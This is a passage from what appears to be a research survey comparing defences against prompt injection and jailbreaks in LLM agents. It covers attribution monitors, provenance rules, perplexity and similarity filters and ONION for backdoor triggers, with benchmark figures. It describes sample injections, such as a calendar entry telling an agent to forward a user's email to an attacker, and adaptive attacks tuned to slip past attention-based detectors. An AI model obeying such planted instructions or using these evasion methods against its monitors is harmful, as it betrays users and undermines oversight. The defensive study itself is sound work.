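where each bracket is 1 if the action appears and 0 otherwise. If both scores are 1, the agent's proposal depends on the quoted passages, and so does the action found by the probe. AgentSentry then raises an alarm. It can also raise one when the scores shift from the request towards the tool content over three successive tool returns, or when the agent proposes a high-stakes action that an earlier probe had exposed.

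In one test, a user asked the agent to arrange a lunch. A calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker and delete the evidence. The agent next proposed looking up a contact, then creating the lunch event. It made the same proposals when AgentSentry removed the instruction from the calendar entry, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. It didn't propose this with the instruction removed, so AgentSentry stopped the call before the agent had opened any email.

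After an alarm, AgentSentry lets the agent continue from the cleaned content. In a set of 560 office-task attacks, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 92% of the users' tasks. Stopping the agent at each alarm would also have prevented every attack, but only 55% of the tasks would have been completed.

### Attack success, completed tasks and delay

All four systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. Kim and colleagues used three kinds of attack. In the table, each arrow goes from the result with no defence to the result with CausalArmor, and the last column gives the time taken on clean tasks relative to no defence.

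| Agent | Clean tasks completed | Attack success, by kind of attack | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 0.6%; 12.0% → 0.4%; 7.1% → 0.4% | 1.30× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% → 82.5% | 2.3% → 0.0%; 3.4% → 0.1%; 19.0% → 0.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% → 86.6% | 5.1% → 0.1%; 5.7% → 0.1%; 8.9% → 0.0% | 1.22× |

The two stronger agents lost six to seven percentage points on clean tasks, or about six of the benchmark's 97 tasks. PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, stopped about as many attacks, but the same three agents completed only 41%, 74% and 77% of clean tasks with it and took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as they did with no defence. Attribution therefore saved time and preserved useful text by limiting how much the system cleaned.

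Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation between a customer and a shopping agent and alters the shop's database in response. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The completion rate on clean tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and those tasks took 1.38 times as long.

In tests by He and colleagues, AttriGuard stopped every attack with fixed wording on AgentDojo and all 400 sampled attacks from Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, task completion without attacks rose from 58% to 67% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 60% to 54% with Llama 3.3 70B. Under one attack, the average time rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 points on travel tasks, some of which take 18 tool calls, because every legitimate call has to pass the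 test.

Zhu and colleagues report that 0.32% of attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded when the agent used a version of MELON that also strengthens the prompt. The agent still completed 68.7% of users' tasks under attack.

Zhang and colleagues ran all four systems on the same three models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. The table averages their results over those models.

| Defence | Attack success | Users' tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed | Clean tasks with an intervention |
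| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.8% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.5% | 33.0% | 66.3% | 17.5% |
| CausalArmor | 12.4% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.3% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 3.8% |

AgentSentry did best, but its own developers ran this comparison. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against it, though the actual success rate could be as high as 0.39%. With Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry roughly doubled the time per task, from 26 to 50 seconds under attack and from 17 to 38 seconds without an attack. AttriGuard took 53 seconds under attack.

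The other systems did worse here than in their developers' tests. CausalArmor let through 12% of attacks instead of less than 1%, possibly because the models and attacks differed. The implementation may also matter. A separate team could not find released code for CausalArmor, so it rebuilt the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and 3.4% of 949 attacks succeeded. For AttriGuard, the choice of tasks may matter too, because He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attack cases from AgentDojo. In these cases, either the attack needed no tool call or the user had explicitly let untrusted content decide what to do. If most of these attacks would have succeeded, leaving them out could account for several percentage points of the gap.

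MELON's false positive rate also varies between tests. *AgentShield* (2026) lists it as 9.3%, compared with 14% to 24% on the three models here.

Every system did worse on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the injected text had to persist for 3 to 24 steps, sometimes in the agent's memory or in pieces spread over several sources. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry, 32 against MELON, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON also prevented the agent from sending the messages users had asked for. In half of the attacks, the agent sent a message to the right person after gathering more data than the user had requested. No single step looked wrong, and AgentSentry relied on the shift in its scores over successive steps. Removing this check increased the number of successful attacks of this kind from 7 to 43 out of 48.

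Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentSentry on OpenClaw, an agent platform that runs on the user's computer. AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and 2 of 60 clean ones.

### "Pay the attached bill"

The main objection to stopping actions this way is that a document can legitimately determine an action. A user who writes "pay the attached bill" has authorised the payment, but the account number and amount are in the bill. If removing the request lowers the log-probability of a 20-token payment call by 3 nats and removing the bill lowers it by 14, the per-token scores are 0.15 and 0.7. CausalArmor therefore flags the bill, even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

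The safety bound fails in the same situation. Its first assumption is that the agent still prefers the right payment when the cleaned span is removed, but the agent needs the bill to identify the payee.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They first looked at 29 high-stakes decisions in benchmark tasks that contained no attack. When the user had given the necessary detail, such as a recipient, the user's text had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases. When the agent had to look the detail up, this fell to 17%. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so they built 24 matched cases of sending money, sending email, or adding someone to a calendar event or Slack.

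In one version of each case, the user supplied the detail; in the other, a legitimate tool returned it. For a payment to Alice, for instance, her account number came from either the user or a banking tool. The user's permission, the account number and the final call were the same in both versions. In a matched unauthorised case, the money went to Mallory instead.

Ahad and colleagues scored each action by subtracting the influence of the untrusted text from that of the user's text, so a lower score made the action look more like an attack. They calculated the scores with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Moving the account number from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Changing the authorised action to an unauthorised one lowered it by only 0.53 and 0.46. On average, a harmless change in where the account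 number came from had about twice the effect of changing who got the money. The pattern was less consistent with Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases.

The score still contained some information about attacks, but no threshold separated the two kinds of call:

| Model and threshold | Authorised calls flagged | Unauthorised calls flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
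| Llama, τ = 0 | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no authorised call flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, τ = 0 | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no authorised call flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Ahad and colleagues also rebuilt CausalArmor. On 26 high-stakes decisions with no attack, their version raised an alarm 18 times and cleaned 53 of 96 tool results. Each alarm added about 2.4 seconds of cleaning.

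After a false alarm, CausalArmor cleans the bill and lets the agent try again, so the agent can still make the payment if the account number and amount survive the cleaning. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, CausalArmor intervened in 56% of clean tasks, but the agent's completion rate was only nine percentage points lower than with no defence, so most interventions must have been harmless. Bills are hard to clean, though, because a demand for payment by a certain date is both an instruction and a fact the agent needs.

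AttriGuard and AgentSentry seem better suited to delegated tasks because they try to keep facts and weaken only commands. But when Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard, it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, with 240 trials of each. The difference is within the margin of error, but a useful defence should block far more unauthorised calls than authorised ones.

The failure came from how AttriGuard selects calls for review. It runs the agent a second time with weakened tool results, and a call skips review if the second run reproduces it exactly. This happened to 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls and only 70 of the authorised ones. The language model that reviews doubtful calls was stricter with unauthorised ones, blocking 85% of those it reviewed compared with 66% of authorised ones.

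Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher's rule-based check. When the external text was consistent with the user's instruction, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 authorised calls and all 24 unauthorised ones. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment might therefore still prevent it by inserting a conflicting instruction.

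In complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks, AttriGuard was more useful than its blocking rates suggest. When the input contained a conflicting instruction, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually returned to the user's task, and 12 of 13 such runs ended with the authorised result. All nine runs in which it blocked an authorised call ended without that result. In the version tested, some blocks also caused AttriGuard to skip its check on the next tool calls, and 18 of 168 high-stakes calls ran unchecked.

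These are small studies of constructed or selected cases, so they do not show how often false alarms would occur in real use. But they undermine the assumption that an authorised action depends mainly on the user's words. Agents often handle delegated tasks, and the tasks that He and colleagues removed from AgentDojo include the most extreme ones, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker could edit. They say that attribution cannot establish whether the document in such a task is authentic.

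### Provenance and permission

Provenance checks record where each value in a tool call came from and apply rules about which sources may supply it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a system that applies these rules to each argument separately, so a web page might be allowed to supply the text of an email but not its recipient. Given perfect information about each value's source, PACT completed every task and stopped every attack in a set of diagnostic tests. With the strongest models, it also stopped all attacks on AgentDojo while completing more tasks than systems that restrict whole calls. In practice, inferring each value's source and writing the right rules remain difficult.

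A rule of this kind works well for the payment to Alice. It can let the banking tool supply her account number and prevent an email from doing so, however much influence either has. But a value from a trusted source can still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user authorises a message to their manager, but the agent takes a different address from a trusted source. A provenance check accepts that address. The paper proposes also checking each important argument against a statement of what the user intended. In the stricter settings, the call is blocked if either check is inconclusive.

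Other systems start from the agent's permissions. In *AIRGuard* (2026), an agent tried to run a packaging script. MELON allowed it because the action fitted the task, while AIRGuard blocked it because the agent had no permission to execute programs. *AGATE* (2026) combines permission with provenance, but in tests it still had difficulty with calls whose arguments the agent had reworded and with legitimate reuse of text from another source. In both cases, comparing the call's content with its sources can give the wrong answer.

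Attackers who know the rules may find further weaknesses. According to *guardscope* (2026), the only published adaptive test of a monitor based on permission rules used a single attack template, and the defence withstood it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is still unknown whether such systems would withstand a strong, optimised attack.

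"Pay the attached bill" remains difficult for all of these defenses. If the rules prevent a bill from naming the recipient, the agent cannot pay a new supplier. If they allow it, the agent can pay a forged bill, because the user did delegate that choice. The forged account number is a plausible detail, not a command, so weakening or removing commands also leaves it in place. A payment system can reduce the risk by setting a spending limit, keeping a list of known payees, or asking the user to confirm the name and amount whenever a document supplies a new account.

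## Does attribution beat perplexity and similarity filters?

Perplexity and similarity filters need only the text, while attribution needs the attacked model's weights or repeated runs of an agent. Attribution also takes more compute, so it is worth using only if it finds hostile text that these filters miss. It can when the text reads like ordinary prose. Against garbled strings, a perplexity filter will usually take less compute and be at least as accurate.

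### Perplexity of a prompt and of a window

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

The term −log P is a token's surprisal. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Text that the model predicts well scores low, while a string of unrelated word fragments can score in the thousands. The simplest filter flags a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt exceeds a threshold.

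Perplexity depends on the average surprisal over all tokens, so a long prompt can hide a short garbled string. Suppose a prompt has 190 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each and 10 garbled tokens with 9 nats each. The average is (190 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 200 = 3.3 nats, which gives a perplexity of 27. The ordinary text alone would have a perplexity of 20, and many harmless prompts score above 27. In a document of 15,000 tokens, the same garbled string would raise the perplexity by only 0.4%.

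A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches of text and uses the highest result. A ten-token window that exactly covers the garbled string has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100. If the string is split evenly between two windows, each averages 6 nats and has a perplexity of about 400, still 20 times the normal level. The highest-scoring window also locates the string to within a few tokens.

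Per-token surprisal can locate the string more precisely, but it is noisy. A surname, a number or the first word of a new topic can be as surprising as a fragment of a jailbreak suffix. A windowed filter is also more likely to flag a clean document by mistake if the document is long, because it checks more windows. A document of 15,000 tokens has 1,500 separate ten-token windows. If one ordinary window in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows behave independently, the filter flags about 14% of clean documents of that length.

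### Garbled attacks and attempts to hide them

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested whole-prompt and windowed perplexity filters on five small open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests, so none of those requests would be flagged. When they added GCG suffixes, at most 1% of the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and none passed the windowed one.

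The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%, reaching 16% with one model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to reject flagged prompts outright, and suggested passing them to another defence.

They then penalised the attack for producing text with high perplexity. The search for a suffix could not satisfy both goals well, and as the penalty grew, the attack soon became no more effective than a plain request. At a penalty that already removed most of the attack's effect, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Some shorter suffixes did better, succeeding 52% of the time on average and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues concluded that perplexity filters could be hard to evade with the attacks then available, but that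 better attacks might change this.

Better attacks did change it. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter from counts of adjacent token pairs, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token *w* after token *v* is

P(w | v) = (number of times *w* follows *v*) / (number of times *v* occurs)

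with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter computes perplexity in rolling windows of eight tokens and passes 99.9% of ordinary prompts. It needs only a lookup table, and an investigator can see exactly which pair of tokens was rare.

Garbled attacks not adapted to the filter almost never got past it. But when Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to stay within its limit, the strongest succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 89% without a filter. In a smaller test with 50 requests on Llama-2-7B, the filter lowered this attack's success rate from 90% to 62%.

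The attack had the same 62% success rate against a windowed filter based on Llama-2-7B's own perplexity, but it took about 4.5 times as much computation as it did against the bigram filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation can make a filter look more secure than it is, because a test with a limited compute budget stops before the attack succeeds. A stricter bigram threshold, which would reject 5% of ordinary text, lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B to about 25%.

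The false positive rate also depends on the language. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, none of which contained a garbled string. The bigram filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 29% of the German, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, but none of the Chinese or Korean. The filter's bigram counts came from mainly English text, in which token pairs from languages that build long words from many parts are rare. A filter set on English prompts could block a large share of the users who write in other languages.

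### Attacks that read like ordinary text

An attacker can evade a perplexity filter by writing fluent instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google in which instructions in an email or calendar entry were meant to make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. One attack added random tokens to an instruction, and two others used a language model to write readable instructions.

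They set the perplexity threshold so that 1% of harmless emails exceeded it. The filter detected 75% of the garbled injections aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable ones. They warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and might cause more false alarms than the emails did.

On Gemini 2.0, the filter seemed much weaker, even against garbled text. With the filter in place, the best garbled injection succeeded 97.8% of the time and the best readable one 99.8%. Part of the difference is that the Gemini 1.5 figures are the share of attack texts the filter caught, while the Gemini 2.0 figures are the success rates of the single most successful text of each kind. If a filter catches 75% of garbled texts and its misses are independent, an attacker with ten of them has a 94% chance of getting at least one through,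 and can then send that text to many people.

Shi and colleagues also developed attacks with the filter in place. The best success rates for these attacks were 62% to 75%, so for two of the three attacks, the versions developed without the filter worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter made it harder to measure the attack's progress without making the model safer.

The same report tests Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention the user's instruction loses. On Gemma 2, an open model, it detected 87% of garbled injections and 69% of readable ones, and flagged 10% of clean emails. The perplexity filter detected 90% of garbled injections developed on Gemma 2 and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and flagged only 0.6% of clean emails. The two tests may not have used exactly the same texts, but they suggest that perplexity is better for garbled injections and that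 attention can reveal readable ones that perplexity misses completely.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Token Highlighter on jailbreaks. The perplexity filter stopped every GCG attack but none of the fluent rewrites, while Token Highlighter missed some GCG attacks but stopped some of the rewrites.

### A filter that never fired

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences using publicly shared jailbreaks, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. The audit used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

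The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds. If the prompts were a random sample, zero detections in 100 would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. Even 3% is very poor, so the main finding stands. The original proposal for this kind of filter already warned that it would not work on jailbreaks written by people.

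Pratap and colleagues say that their jailbreaks have lower perplexity than harmless prompts, so no threshold could separate the two. They report no perplexity values and no results on harmless prompts. They also describe 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio" rule, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that detected nothing.

Their results for erase-and-check bear more directly on localization. Kumar and colleagues showed that this procedure works if deleting the end of a prompt exposes a plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, or up to about 200 tokens on average. The average attack success rate was 13.16% for all three fractions, and the safety classifier gave every shortened version of a given prompt the same verdict. A role-play has no removable suffix, so neither perplexity nor deletion from the end can separate the jailbreak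 from the request.

The other defences did little better. Without any defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average, and four of the six models refused all of them. With each of the five defences for single prompts, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%. One method that adds random typing errors raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The audit included 30 such comparisons, so about one change this large could occur by chance.

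### Removing the words that raise perplexity

Perplexity can also help to find backdoor triggers. ONION removes each word of a text in turn and uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure the change in perplexity:

ΔPPLᵢ = PPL(whole text) − PPL(text without word *i*)

A rare trigger word in the middle of a sentence makes the text less probable, so removing the word lowers the perplexity and gives that word a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The score is calculated much like a leave-one-out score, but it measures how well a word fits the text instead of how much the word affects the classifier's answer.

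Li and colleagues tested ONION and AttDef on the same backdoored classifiers and set both thresholds by the same rule. AttDef scores words by their contribution to the predicted label. The table shows how many percentage points each defence cut from the attack success rate and how long it took to find the triggers in one text.

| Texts | Average length in words | Reduction, ONION | Reduction, AttDef | Seconds, ONION | Seconds, AttDef |
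| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 19 | 44.9 | 50.7 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Tweets | 25 | 63.5 | 24.4 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| News articles | 32 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 1.86 | 0.26 |
| Full film reviews | 228 | 0.1 | 51.3 | 1.98 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 44.4 | 48.3 | 1.52 | 0.32 |

The averages are close, but individual results differ widely. ONION had almost no effect on full film reviews, because one word barely changes the perplexity of a long text. Suppose each ordinary word has a surprisal of 4 nats and a trigger has 10. In a text of 20 words, removing the trigger lowers the perplexity by 19, from 74 to 55. In a text of 230 words, it lowers the perplexity by only 1.4, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of removing other words. Computing ONION's score within a short window around each word would probably reduce this problem.

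On tweets, ONION did much better. It still scored higher, 69 points to 61, when each tweet contained one trigger word instead of three.

The comparison also depends on the kind of trigger. Across the four datasets, ONION reduced the success of trigger words by an average of 52 points and AttDef by 48. When the trigger was a complete sentence, ONION reduced it by only 20 points on average and AttDef by 50. Each word in a fluent sentence fits the words around it, so removing one is as likely to make the text stranger as more natural. AttDef can still detect such a sentence through its effect on the label.

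The two defences reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, 1.6 points for ONION and 1.7 for AttDef. AttDef was about four to seven times as fast, because ONION runs GPT-2 once for every word. But AttDef needs access to the classifier's weights, while ONION uses the classifier only to choose the threshold.

### Similarity to known attacks

Another cheap filter compares each span of the input with a library of past attacks. The comparison may look for identical phrases or use embeddings:

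score(s) = maxₖ cos( h(s), h(aₖ) )

where *h* turns text into a vector and a₁, a₂, … are the stored attacks. Unlike perplexity, this can catch a readable attack, provided someone has used a similar one before. The matching span also gives the location directly. Comparing the library with the whole document would work less well, since the honest text would dominate the document's vector, much as it dominates the average in whole-prompt perplexity.

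The tests by Shi, Pratap and Li and their colleagues don't include this kind of filter, so the evidence is indirect. Trained classifiers are the nearest equivalent, because they learn from examples of attacks and can recognise some new wordings. One such classifier helped PromptLocate mark injections accurately in short texts, but another, PIGuard, let most injections in long government reports succeed.

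A defense that stops old attacks can still fail against new ones. At Google, Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections using thousands of examples that had worked on earlier models. On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but newly developed injections succeeded up to 94.6% of the time in one calendar scenario. Although this training changed the model rather than adding a filter, a filter that checks prompts against a library of known attacks would have a similar weakness, since language models can reword a successful injection in thousands of ways.

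A similarity filter would also flag a security newsletter that quotes a known injection, even if the model ignored the quotation. It could miss a planted falsehood, such as a wrong date in a database, because the falsehood need not resemble any earlier attack.

### Similarity to the output

Instead of using context traceback, an investigator with a bad response can look for the input span that most resembles it, by shared words or by embeddings. This takes less compute. Xiao and colleagues compared two similarity methods with ContextCite and their own method, TokenShapley, on ordinary question answering and summaries. Embedding similarity compares a single vector for each span with a single vector for the response, while hidden-state similarity compares the language model's internal vectors token by token.

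Higher is better in every row of the table. Where Xiao and colleagues tested several models, the figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. ContextCite used 64 ablations.

| Task | Embedding similarity | Hidden-state similarity | ContextCite | TokenShapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the passage behind a quoted answer | 53% | 84% | not tested | 93% |
| Find the passage behind key words in an answer | 70% | 71% | not tested | 82% |
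| Find the value that goes with a random key | 58% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the answer's source in a Wikipedia page (F1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fall in a summary's log-probability after removing the chosen sentences | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 1.01 |

Both similarity methods did worse than attribution on every task, except that hidden-state similarity beat ContextCite on random keys when ContextCite used only eight ablations. A single vector for a whole passage mostly represents its topic, which many passages in a context share. TokenShapley's results are less clear evidence that attribution beats similarity, because its nearest-neighbour lookup also relies on similarity.

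Only the test in the last row measures cause. It removes the chosen sentences and checks whether the model still assigns the response a high probability. ContextCite has an advantage on this test because it fits its scores to nearly the same quantity. The other rows show whether a method found the text that supports the answer.

Xiao and colleagues note, however, that searching for the exact text would score 100% in the test with random keys, far above the embedding method. In tests by Wang and colleagues, searching for the wrong answer might also have found many of the planted falsehoods that AttnTrace traced.

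Xiao and colleagues did not test attacks, and similarity could easily fail when the output doesn't repeat the attack's wording. For example, if an instruction hidden in a paper made a model write a favourable review, the review would resemble the rest of the paper more than the instruction.

### Which method suits which threat

The table compares the filters with the main attribution methods. For ONION and the two kinds of similarity matching, it lists the false alarms that their designs make likely, because the tests above did not measure false alarms by type.

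| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Access to the attacked model | Cost | Typical false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-prompt perplexity | Garbled suffixes on short requests | Readable attacks; garbled strings in long documents | None | One pass through any language model | Code, web addresses, mathematics |
| Windowed or bigram perplexity | Garbled strings, with their location | Readable attacks; garbled attacks adapted to the filter | None | One pass, or a table lookup | The same, plus languages that are rare in the reference text |
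| ONION | Out-of-place trigger words in short texts | Trigger sentences; triggers in long texts | Labels on clean texts, to set the threshold | One GPT-2 pass per word | Rare names and technical terms |
| Similarity to known attacks | Reused attacks, including readable ones | New wordings; false facts | None | One embedding per span and a search | Articles that quote attacks |
| Similarity to the output | Planted text that the response repeats | Instructions that change the response without appearing in it | The response | A word search, or one embedding per span | Honest passages on the same topic |
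| AttDef | Trigger words and sentences, even in long texts | Many triggers in informal writing | Weights | One forward and one backward pass, plus ELECTRA | Ordinary words that affect the label |
| Token Highlighter | Garbled suffixes; some fluent jailbreaks | Many fluent rewrites | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | Question words and "please" |
| Attention Tracker | Garbled and readable injections in short inputs | Many injections in agents' tool results | Attention weights | Almost none beyond reading the prompt | Long clean documents |
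| AttnTrace | Instructions and false facts in long documents | Passages beyond its fixed quota | The response, plus attention weights from the model or a surrogate | About 10 to 40 seconds per response | Honest passages that influenced the answer |

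## Can an attacker steer the model and still escape attribution?

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, wants to change what the model does and keep the planted text from standing out. These aims arguably conflict, because if the planted text changed the output, removing all of it must undo the change.

Let *A* be the set of spans that the attacker planted, *N* the set of all spans, and v(R) the probability of the bad response when the context contains only the spans in *R*. The effect of the attack is

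E(A) = v(N) − v(N ∖ A)

The attacker cannot make E(A) small without giving up the attack. When an investigator deletes the planted spans one at a time, the successive falls in probability add up to E(A). If six planted spans raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.92, at least one of the six deletions must lower it by 0.15 or more, whatever the order. But if the spans are interchangeable copies, the first five deletions may change almost nothing, and nearly all of the 0.90 fall then comes with the sixth.

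### Gaps in the argument

The investigator does not know which spans belong to *A*. A context of 112 passages, about the average in the MuSiQue tests, has 6,216 pairs of passages and 6.2 million groups of four, so deleting every group is impractical. Methods instead score spans separately or search through groups selectively, and both shortcuts can miss spans in *A*. Leave-one-out scores miss repeated text, as in the earlier example of two interchangeable spans. Single-span scores miss an instruction that works only when several pieces are present.

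Attackers can also merge their text with information the user needs. When a passage contains both an injected instruction and the answer to the user's question, deleting it changes the response even if the model ignored the instruction. The passage therefore gets a high attribution score, which is correct but is not evidence of an attack.

Using a surrogate model gives attackers another opening, because E(A) concerns the model that wrote the response, and the surrogate's scores may differ. Kim and colleagues compute CausalArmor's scores with a surrogate. They cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from models that differed tenfold in size had a correlation of 0.94. But an attacker can look for unusual text on which the two models' scores differ. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers who know which surrogate a system uses could optimise against a copy of it, and they advise operators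 to keep the choice of surrogate secret or change it regularly.

Attention and gradient scores are computed without removing any text, so the argument does not apply to them. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can find text that strongly affects the model but gets a normal-looking score. Tests of two attention methods gave opposite answers.

### Two attention methods, two opposite results

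Attention Tracker flags a prompt when its last token attends too little to the user's instruction. In their independent evaluation of injection defences, Jia and colleagues searched for injected text that kept this attention high and still made the model do the attacker's task. They write that the search lowered the attention score, but their formula raises it, as evasion requires. The table shows the share of injections that Attention Tracker missed.

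| What the search could change | OpenPromptInjection | MMLU-PI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (fixed wording) | 0% | 69% |
| The text leading up to the instruction | 66% | 100% |
| That text and the instruction | 96% | 100% |
| That text, the instruction and its data | 96% | 100% |

Every injection that evaded detection also made the model give the attacker's answer. Jia and colleagues suggest that changing the instruction helped because it no longer looked like a clear instruction. The adaptive tests used 50 injections from the first benchmark and 25 from the second, so the true miss rate behind a measured rate of 100% could be as low as about 86%. The first benchmark is more informative because Attention Tracker already missed most injections on the second before anyone adapted the attack.

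Wang and colleagues ran a similar search against AttnTrace, which scores each passage by the attention it receives from the response. They planted one text after ten clean documents and looked for wording that would produce the attacker's answer while drawing little attention. AttnTrace then had to pick the single most responsible text. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the attack.

| Aim of the search | Attack success | Attack success after removing AttnTrace's pick | Precision and recall |
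| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 80–90% | 2% | 1.0 |
| The attacker's answer | 98–100% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Low attention | 28–62% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Both | 94–98% | 2% | 1.0 |

The remaining 2% was also the rate with no attack. When the search had both aims, it was hard to get the planted text's attention below about three times the level of ordinary clean text. Wang and colleagues conclude that text can hardly produce a chosen answer without drawing the model's attention. The third row partly supports this, because many attacks stopped working when the search aimed only for low attention. Precision and recall are calculated only over successful attacks, so planted texts that drew too little attention to work do not lower AttnTrace's scores.

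One possible reason for the opposite results is that the two methods measure different things. Attention Tracker measures how much attention the user's instruction keeps, but a model can attend to both that instruction and the planted text. If the instruction's share stays at 0.6, an injection can still receive 0.2. AttnTrace measures attention to the planted text itself. In this test, the planted text stated the attacker's answer word for word, so Llama-3.1-8B could copy it. A transformer carries information from one token to another only through attention, so it is hard to copy an answer without measurable attention to its source. An instruction that only makes a review more favourable would be a harder test, because it contains no answer to copy.

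A response can depend on planted text without attending to it directly. In jailbreak experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues, most of a suffix's effect passed through the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. An injection that worked this way could influence the response even if the response attended mainly to the markers.

Timing may also matter. To evade Attention Tracker, an attacker has to control attention at one position, before the model writes anything. AttnTrace averages attention over the whole response and needs no fixed threshold, since it only has to rank the planted text above the clean text. It also has the advantage of starting after someone has noticed that the response is bad. PromptLocate points out that an attack that evades an automatic detector also evades localization, because localization is never run. If a system ran AttnTrace only after an alarm from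 Attention Tracker, 48 of the 50 strongest injections on OpenPromptInjection would never reach it.

The remaining explanation is that the AttnTrace test was weaker. AttnTrace chose among 11 texts instead of 112, and the attacker planted only one. More importantly, the search lowered the average attention over all tokens in the planted text, which is related to AttnTrace's score but differs from it because AttnTrace scores a text by its five most-attended tokens.

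Wang and colleagues also restricted AttnTrace to one of the model's layers to help the attacker, who then had to control attention only there. The version they attacked therefore differs from the one in their main experiments. With 47 to 49 successful attacks on 50 questions, a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

The tests also used models of different sizes, with 1.5 billion parameters for Attention Tracker and 8 billion for AttnTrace. Attention from the response to the text is probably harder to disguise than attention to the user's instruction, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference in results comes from which attention is measured. A fairer comparison would attack both methods on the same model and inputs, and optimize each attack against the exact score that method computes.

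The attack on Attention Tracker uses a general design, and an attacker can replace the attention score with any other detector's score. BASIS, PIShield and the gradient-based jailbreak detectors all reduce an input to one or two scores, so they face the same kind of attack. Some scores are harder to optimise against. Gradient Cuff, for instance, samples several replies and adds random noise, which makes it hard for an attacker to measure progress. That could slow the attacker's search without making the detector safer, as happened with perplexity filters in the tests at Google.

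### Texts that work together

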